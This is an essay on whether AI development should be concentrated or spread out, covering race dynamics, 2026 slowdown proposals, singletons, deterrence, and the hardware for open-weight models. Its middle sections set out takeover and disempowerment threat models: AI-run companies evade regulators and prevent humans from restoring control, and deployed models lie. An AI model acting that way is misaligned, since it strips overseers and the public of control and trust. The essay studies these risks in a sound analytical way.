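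The commenter doubted that solutions would spread, because companies would have to give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson answered that an aligned AGI could help in other ways, such as producing evidence about whether other companies' systems were safe. He thought the "good apple" argument was much stronger for the next few years, but that it might fail once AI could design weapons that could end the world. The commenter later pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers had used them anyway, which suggests that consumer pressure does little for safety. Davidson agreed but gave this little weight, because he doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing, but he still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and that two were better than six.

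The number of chances for a catastrophe depends on how many projects there are and how often each one trains a new model. One project that rushes through ten generations of models creates as many chances as five projects that train two each. Merging the five projects reduces the danger only if the merged project uses its freedom from competition to train less often or more carefully.

### Is the race worth winning?

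A national project is much more attractive to a government that thinks it must reach AGI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it is likely to win.

They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. In the first row below, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The second row shows their revision, which accounts for the dangers of a race. The third row is an invented variation.

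| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the added dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| If winning is worth less | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

They stress that a race leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop after a bad result. Even if AI is aligned, its owners could misuse it, or a rival could start a war to prevent them from getting it. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by locating the submarines that a country relies on to retaliate. Treaties and laws that might deal with these problems take time to negotiate, however fast the technology moves.

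Yet the dilemma remains in the second row, because a country whose rival is racing still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do if it knows its rival will race, and they note that human extinction may be far worse than the rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, which would make holding back better even against a rival that races.

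They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. That might take a very large lead, and a country that was falling behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone would then be worth less. In the third row, where it is worth only 2, a country does better by holding back as long as its rival does the same, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. Each country then needs assurance that the other will hold back, which inspections and treaties can help provide. But theft and sabotage would also make a close race more dangerous while it lasted.

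### What competitors can do for safety

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. The practical benefit of developing their methods separately was that each company had tests and habits the other lacked.

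But the exercise covered models that were already on sale, and neither company could block the other's release. Competitors also have a commercial interest in finding fault, as Anthropic had when it tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Government institutes and non-profit evaluators such as METR can do similar work without that conflict of interest. Under a single national project, though, most people who have trained frontier models would work for the organization being evaluated.

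Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes competition can spread good practice as well as catch faults. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its competitors towards superintelligence while encouraging them to adopt standards he considers far too low.

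Different companies can also have the same faults. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If companies train their agents similarly, a company testing a rival's agents may miss a fault because its own models behave in a similar way.

### Attempts to slow down in late 2026

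Slowing down AI development was a fringe demand until the Hugging Face break-in led chief executives to discuss it in public. By early September, some companies had temporarily changed their pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

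Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

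He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay selling shares to the public. An evaluator without such backing can still say publicly that a company broke its promise, but the company may accept the embarrassment.

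Amodei also warned that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult without the government's support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, and an agreement to delay better models can look like a violation whatever the motive. A company can legally slow down by itself, but that is when it has most to lose, and a joint slowdown may end up in court. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

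In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

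Using perplexity as a shared measure would make it easier to tell whether a company was breaking an agreement. But companies would have to measure it on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Later training and better tools can also make models more capable without changing their perplexity, so companies might focus on those instead.

On 30 November, the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months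 apart. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but evaluators inside the company could.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small in the group's model because Anthropic's other research continues. Six weeks may be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still hardly change when the world gets dangerous AI. The estimate leaves out what Anthropic might gain from better security, one of its stated reasons for waiting.

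Waiting periods look more effective. Amodei wants a law that would stop a company from using a much better model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If that version stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from one group's model, with wide ranges, but they suggest that limiting how companies use AI in research matters more than delaying one training run.

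### Would fewer organizations find restraint easier?

An agreement among fewer parties is easier to keep. If each company independently has a 90% chance of honouring a slowdown, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two companies and 59% with five. Fewer companies are also easier to inspect. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

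A company that pauses alone has to believe that its absence won't make matters worse. One commenter on Anthropic's delay imagined that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic hurries and 60% if anyone else does. In that case, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. But every company may think this about itself, and then all of them keep going. This has much the same effect as enmity in the race model, even if the companies bear one another no ill will. Merging them removes the problem within a country, because no domestic competitor is left to take the lead.

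Merging the American projects would still leave competition between countries. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A merged project could use that time to reduce risk before a Chinese competitor caught up, whereas an American company today may have only weeks before another American company catches up. A year would be plenty of time if Amodei is right about how much could be done in it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, which would require an agreement with China no matter how many American projects there are.

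The leaders of a single project also have to want to slow down. Altman and Amodei can cite each other when they ask for restraint, and their employees can leave for a more careful company. In a project that exists to beat China, someone who wanted to wait might have no more careful company to join, and the public might never learn about the disagreement.

### Three ways to organize development

The main proposals for organizing development are a merged national project, an international laboratory and several companies under common rules.

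| Arrangement | Racing | Power | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged national project | Ends at home; may intensify abroad | One project, closely tied to one government | One target with strong protection |
| International laboratory | Ends among the members | Several governments, if each has a real say | One target, with staff from many countries |
| Several regulated companies | Continues within legal limits | Several companies and a regulator | Several targets, as safe as the weakest |

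People often compare an international laboratory to CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that many countries fund together. A laboratory that both the United States and China joined could remove the race that a national project leaves in place. It would also be the hardest of the three to create, because the two countries would have to trust each other with a technology that both consider vital to their security. Members would need a way to detect secret projects elsewhere. Urgent decisions might also take longer if more countries had a veto. In a looser version, several laboratories would train models at the same time on an agreed schedule, so that no member depended on a single institution.

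Regulated companies are closest to what exists now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's long-term plan is international. Amodei's legislative proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and the waiting period, would also keep the companies separate. The commenter who compared AGI to an urn thinks that rules strong enough to work are a form of centralization, because one authority would decide who may train what. Davidson replied that this is still very different from one project having sole control of the technology. A regulator that can only forbid a training run has less power than an organization that owns the resulting model, though a corrupt regulator could still favour one company.

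Forethought describes an arrangement between the first and the third. A central project would do only pretraining and safety tests, and would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Only one project would then do risky first training runs, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. But all the products would inherit any fault in the shared model, and the companies would depend on the project for the next model. Under another Forethought proposal, companies would keep training their own models but would need a central body's approval for any significantly more capable than existing ones. That looks like the better first step for a government that is unsure, because it could tighten the rules or merge the companies later, but might be unable to break up a national project that already had the strongest AI.

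## One dominant power or many

The number of organizations developing AI now does not determine how many powers will be left once AI is very capable. A race among several companies could end in a unipolar outcome, in which one actor can prevail over all the others, and a single project could lead to a multipolar outcome, in which several powers remain.

One of several AI developers could become dominant if a small lead compounds. Suppose the leading project is three months ahead of a rival on the same path, and that each project's capability, on some scale, doubles every year. The leader stays 19% ahead. Now suppose AI speeds up AI research so much that each doubling takes half as long as the last, going from a year to six months to three. After 21 months the leader is twice as capable as its rival. Eleven weeks later it is more than seven times as capable, although the rival is still only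 three months behind. Doubling times can't keep halving for long, but a short burst may be enough if the leader uses it to stop the rival from catching up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin raised this possibility by asking whether competitors in such an unpredictable race would stay close to one another.

Many powers could also emerge after a single developer succeeds first. The United States alone built the first atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Spies helped, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. AI could spread faster because a thief needs only to copy a file, though using the AI widely would still take many chips.

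The number of powers also depends on who controls the developers. Five American companies may compete fiercely and still amount to one power in world politics if the US government can direct all of them.

### The case for a single power

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and everyone eventually adopted it. A singleton could leave people as free to pursue different aims as a liberal democracy does.

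All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton would have no rivals, so it would end arms races, including those that tempt AI developers to cut corners on safety. If people created it before anyone gained a decisive technological advantage, it could also share the benefits instead of letting one state or elite take them. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international institutions. His prediction doesn't imply that the singleton will be good.

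*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more urgent reason to want one dominant power. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough to make one, anybody could have destroyed a city.

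Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

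A single authority would help with some vulnerabilities much more than others:

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's illustration | What a single authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made from household materials | Stop them, if it can watch individuals closely enough |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Nuclear forces that a surprise attack could wipe out | Dismantle the weapons and inspect every state |
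| Many people each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Make every state do its share |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little, because it would probably go ahead by mistake |

The last row matters a great deal for loss of control. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Better coordination wouldn't have corrected their calculation. A world authority that wrongly believed its AI was safe could make a similar mistake, although without rivals it would have time to check.

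The case for a single authority is strongest where small groups can cause mass destruction, because partial measures achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilization. The number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, with each tenfold range about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people is a change of only 0.3 of a tenfold step, which is 10% of an uncertainty spanning three steps and 5% of one spanning six. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people who can use a dangerous AI model would reduce the risk only slightly, and restrictions would have to shrink that number a hundredfold or more to make a large difference.

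That is why Bostrom considers extreme surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for signs that someone is preparing an attack and alerts officers. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would have to be in place before the dangerous invention, because officials might have only days or hours to react.

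Readers often take Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as a recommendation for surveillance and world government. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the hypothesis, points out that Bostrom claims such surveillance would be necessary only under certain conditions, for example if one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and explicitly declines to weigh them against the benefits.

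### No outside correction

Those drawbacks are serious. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, people can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of this is possible if one power rules everywhere. As Bostrom writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." A singleton with good surveillance might also be able to prevent every internal challenge and so last forever.

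The ability to recover can matter more than how often a government goes wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that each government has a 1% chance per year of turning tyrannical, and that outside pressure gives each tyranny a 5% chance per year of ending. In the long run, about a sixth of governments will be tyrannies at any time. A singleton with the same 1% chance and no way to recover has a 63% chance of becoming a tyranny within a century. If its yearly chance is only 0.1%, the risk is under 10% after a century but 63% after a thousand years. A good singleton could reduce this danger by deliberately keeping different societies within it, but only for as long as it chose to keep them.

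Creating a singleton could also be dangerous. A state that tried to do so by force would have to defeat others that could fight back. A small group could also use AI to seize a state, as in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, and then use the state to dominate the world. Bostrom notes that even a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would satisfy his argument about vulnerability. The argument therefore has little bearing on whether such a power would be just. An authority strong enough to suppress any dangerous technology could also suppress its critics.

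### Many powers that can defend themselves

Buterin hopes to make a world of many powers safe enough that nobody needs a single authority. In essays since 2023 he has called this approach "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration. It involves speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filters, vaccines, secure software and better tools for judging information. His December 2025 essay, *Balance of Power*, adds a concern about how large organizations can grow. Their growth used to be limited because they were hard to manage and their knowledge leaked to competitors. Automation and closed software weaken both limits, so Buterin wants policies that spread technology more widely.

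He illustrates the effect of easy defence with geography. Seafaring island powers tended to value freedom and trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. The comparison is suggestive, but being hard to attack doesn't stop a power from attacking others. Britain was an island too, and it conquered a large part of the world.

Bostrom similarly recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. He and Buterin disagree about how much this can achieve. Bostrom thinks it gains time but cannot solve a problem in which destruction keeps the advantage however advanced technology becomes. Buterin's position, which might be called defensive pluralism, assumes that such problems are rare or that people can find a defence in time. It also assumes that no competitor pulls so far ahead that the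 others' defences stop working, a possibility Buterin raised in the interview.

A defence also has to reach the people who need it. Air filters in a government bunker would protect only the people inside. If protection is expensive, a world of many powers may be safe for rich countries and companies but dangerous for everyone else.

### Failure without a villain

Even if no power attacks another, competition among them could push people aside. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates how this could happen with a story about a "production web".

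The story starts with software that helps managers make profitable decisions and soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until together they can produce almost anything they need. They replace their remaining workers, on generous terms, and improve their own software. They also stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, so regulators can no longer track their transactions. Courts do little to stop them, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers and the companies are selling people plenty of cheap goods.

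By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies no longer need customers, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries give way. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Similarly, aligning or closing one company would not help if competitive pressure led another to take its place. He therefore wants researchers to work on reducing that pressure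 and on ways for companies and their AI systems to cooperate, as well as on aligning each system.

Several readers objected that the companies in the story are simply misaligned. They argued that an AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would not let them suffocate. It would warn the board, and it could keep people alive with a tiny fraction of what the company produced. One reader added that well-aligned systems could work out how to cooperate.

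Critch replied that boards would give up control step by step. At first the AI executive meets its board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that its decisions will get worse, and the board may wish every company would slow down, but no board can arrange that alone. Competition law can also make it risky for companies to agree to slow down. Critch also argued that alignment is a matter of degree. If an AI executive decides as its board would wish 99.99% of the time, it has practically no chance of making a million decisions without departing from the board's wishes.

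That calculation is less alarming if people notice most lapses and correct them. The story therefore depends heavily on boards giving up their meetings and never resuming them. It is easy to imagine companies in a close race doing this, but harder to believe that nobody would restore control once the water was running out, unless AI systems or the people who profited from them were actively preventing it. In that case, it would no longer be a story without a villain.

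*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this kind of argument from companies to governments and culture. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, who can strike, companies need customers, who can go elsewhere, and governments need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and voters. As AI replaces human labour and thought, these checks weaken. The economy, the state and culture could then drift away from what people want, even without a sudden breakthrough or an openly hostile AI system.

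*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to disaster in which AI becomes good enough for widespread use and displaces people from jobs, until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. No single system or event causes this, so much of the remedy lies outside AI laboratories, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A government could prevent this outcome by taxing automated companies and paying everyone an income. But people who lived on that income could no longer strike, and would depend on the government's willingness to keep paying.

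*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is fair if progress stops before AI can replace people in most kinds of work. If it stops later, companies could keep replacing people with the systems they already have, so the interruption would not necessarily help.

A separate objection is that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower anyone permanently, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out. People may keep the right to overrule the systems, the means to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The argument needs a reason why all of these would fail. They might all fail if people lose the skills to run things themselves, or if every attempt to take back control makes a country poorer than its neighbours. But both are predictions about politics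 that don't follow from the technology alone.

A single dominant power might not prevent gradual disempowerment. It would not face pressure to automate to keep up with rivals. But with no enemies and very little need for its people, its government would have fewer practical reasons than any previous state to care what they wanted.

### Deterrence among a few powers

In a world between one dominant power and very many, a few states restrain one another by threats. Nuclear deterrence is the usual model. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, largely because missile submarines were hard to find, and strategists generally think this made the rivalry more stable. Before then, American war plans had been much more inclined towards striking first in a crisis. Bostrom considers what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track. Only the side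 that struck first would have survived, so fear alone might have started a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence for AI called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this, none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and want to make it more stable by clarifying how each would escalate.

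Critics doubt that a government could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack, that sabotage would set it back for long, or that a nuclear-armed state would accept the damage without retaliating. The first problem may be the hardest, because an AI lead grows gradually, without a distinct event like a missile launch to respond to. A state that attacks too early starts a needless conflict, but if it waits, it may find it is too late.

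Deterrence by sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence, which became more stable when each side's weapons became harder to destroy. Sabotage deters only while AI projects remain easy to damage. If a country buries its data centres or spreads a training run over two dozen sites, its rivals lose the ability to stop it. A rival that sees this coming has a reason to strike before the work is finished, so protecting AI projects could make war more likely.

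Threats of sabotage might still give governments more time to negotiate, since a government that expects sabotage gains less from racing. But they don't deter small groups that don't care whether they survive, and they can't stop the spread of a model whose weights are already public.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study, covered both competition and concentration of power, so it gives some idea of which danger specialists consider greater. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization and 68 in competitive dynamics.

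Experts rated each risk under two scenarios, business as usual and one in which governments and organizations take cost-effective measures. For each scenario, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. After the first and second rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

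| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |

The two business-as-usual figures are too close to rank, but the difference after countermeasures is more interesting. The researchers warn that some risks may have fallen further because they started higher, but that doesn't explain this difference, since power centralization started slightly higher and fell less. The experts' comments fit the idea that concentration is harder to reverse. One called it perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organizations that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it. Another thought companies could make their race less intense fairly easily, for example by forming a mutual insurance company and policing one another through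 it, but was less sure about races between countries. The difference may still be due to chance, because the groups rating the two risks only partly overlapped and each expert had to guess what the countermeasures would be.

There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The study's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than mass death or a permanent loss of freedom. The category of power centralization included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking more about inequality than tyranny. People who agree to take a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a good forecasting record. In forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million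 deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The panel was also asked about dangers up to 2030 in a world with both several competing developers and some concentration of power. It was not asked to compare a future with one dominant power to one with many.

### When attack is easier than defence

Whether one dominant power is safer than many depends mostly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If one attacker can do enormous harm before anyone can respond, every additional power or group with the means to attack adds to the danger, and the case for a single authority is strong. If defenders can contain most attacks and recover from the rest, many powers can coexist and protect one another from tyranny. For loss of control, the comparison similarly depends on whether several well-behaved AI systems could contain a misbehaving one.

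Two weapons that are equally hard to make can pose very different risks. Bostrom imagines that five people with moderate skills could build one crude atomic bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

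Suppose 100 groups a year try to release such a pathogen, and defences stop 99% of the attempts. On average, one attempt a year would succeed, which is enough to cause a catastrophe. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1%, the defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts. AI could make this harder by increasing the number of groups, because one motivated person with AI might be able to do what used to take a team of experts (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). Better air filters and faster vaccines could offset this, but they take years to build up.

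If the 100 groups attack software instead, one success might shut down a hospital's computers for weeks, which can kill people. But the hospital can restore its files, and once someone finds the flaw that let the attackers in, it can be repaired everywhere. Defences that stop 99% of attempts may be good enough, as long as repairs reach hospitals and power companies as well as browser makers. They may not be enough if attackers can disable a whole country's electricity for months, because the victims might not recover in time.

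So the choice between one power and many shouldn't rest on a single technology. A world that needs close control over pathogens may still do well with thousands of independent software developers. The balance can also change over time, because vulnerabilities, as Bostrom describes them, open when someone discovers a cheap means of destruction and close when an affordable defence arrives. A temporary authority would suit a danger that passes, but once it was powerful enough to meet that danger, it might refuse to disband.

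Narrower controls avoid some of this difficulty. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it, and they could license certain kinds of laboratory work. This would concentrate authority over only one dangerous step. Such controls work only while making a pathogen requires something that a few suppliers can control. If ordinary materials were enough, as with Bostrom's bomb made of glass and metal, governments would again have to choose between monitoring everyone and accepting the risk that someone would try.

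## How the four kinds limit or strengthen one another

Owners of large computers can limit who uses a published AI model, because nobody can use the weights without chips to run them. Similarly, a DNA supplier can refuse an order for a pathogen even if its genetic sequence is public. The computer owners' power matters less if the model needs little hardware or if a smaller model can soon do the same work.

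### The hardware a published model needs

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters. AMD (2026) puts its files at 1.56 terabytes, which would need at least 20 accelerators (chips built for AI) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The files would take up 1.4 terabytes if every parameter were stored at four bits, but Moonshot stored some more precisely.

AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight of its own accelerators, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. It checked the model's answers on a mathematics test but made no claims about speed. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving customers, according to Northflank, which sells hosting. Covenant-72B's participants paid about $50 an hour to rent eight large Nvidia chips. At that rate, 16 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, would cost about $17,000 a week. An organized criminal group could pay that, but few people could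 run the model this way at home.

Most layers of Kimi K3 contain 896 subnetworks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them in each layer for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones, but the model reads only about 26 of their 1,446 gigabytes per token. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* therefore proposes running it on older servers with plenty of ordinary memory, plus a graphics card, which may be cheaper.

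Such a machine would be slow, so scarce hardware would seriously hinder large hacking campaigns but hardly hinder someone who needs a few good answers about biology. At five tokens a second, a 3,000-token answer about a laboratory method would take ten minutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt in the British and American institutes' simulated network attack. At the same speed, that many tokens would take more than seven months, though somewhat less in practice because a model reads text faster than it writes.

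Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

More recent results also suggest that models on consumer hardware lag closed models by less than a year. The investor Tunguz reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a laptop, scores 52 on Artificial Analysis's general index, one point above GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026. But one user complains in *Bench maxed* that Alibaba's published scores are misleading because the model reasons at great length by default. Long reasoning lets a small model make up for knowledge it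 lacks, but makes it slower.

Most of this progress came from better models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The best model's score on the same index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

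Large open models already trail closed ones by several months, so the need for a data centre probably adds only another three to six months before people can run a comparable model at home.

### What chip owners and hosts can control

Khawam (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but "only at the right chokepoints." The developer is no longer one of them. In June 2026, a single letter to Anthropic ended all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A similar letter to Moonshot about Kimi K3 could end access through Moonshot's own service, but anyone with a copy of the weights could keep running the model.

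American export law is of little help here. Tech Policy Press explains that the licensing rule for model weights has not applied to open-weight models, because nobody can contain them after publication, and that the Commerce Department isn't enforcing the rule. The law on hosted models is unsettled. A Harvard Law Review blog essay raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply, since the weights stay where they are.

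Governments can still regulate chips, but people don't need to own chips to use them. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build a data centre anywhere and connect to it remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China uses cloud computing to get around American chip controls. It also found that China depends on foreign cloud computing, which gives the United States some influence that Washington has not fully used.

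Restricting remote access takes more work than stopping a shipment, because a cloud company would have to keep checking who its customers are and perhaps what they are doing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the task as managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. The same study concludes that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and does not appear to weaken China's effort to make its own chips.

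Hosting companies are the other chokepoint, since many users pay a host to run open models for them. Another Lawfare article reports on American proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table." Developers of closed models screen requests and ban customers who plan attacks, and a less drastic rule could require hosts to do the same.

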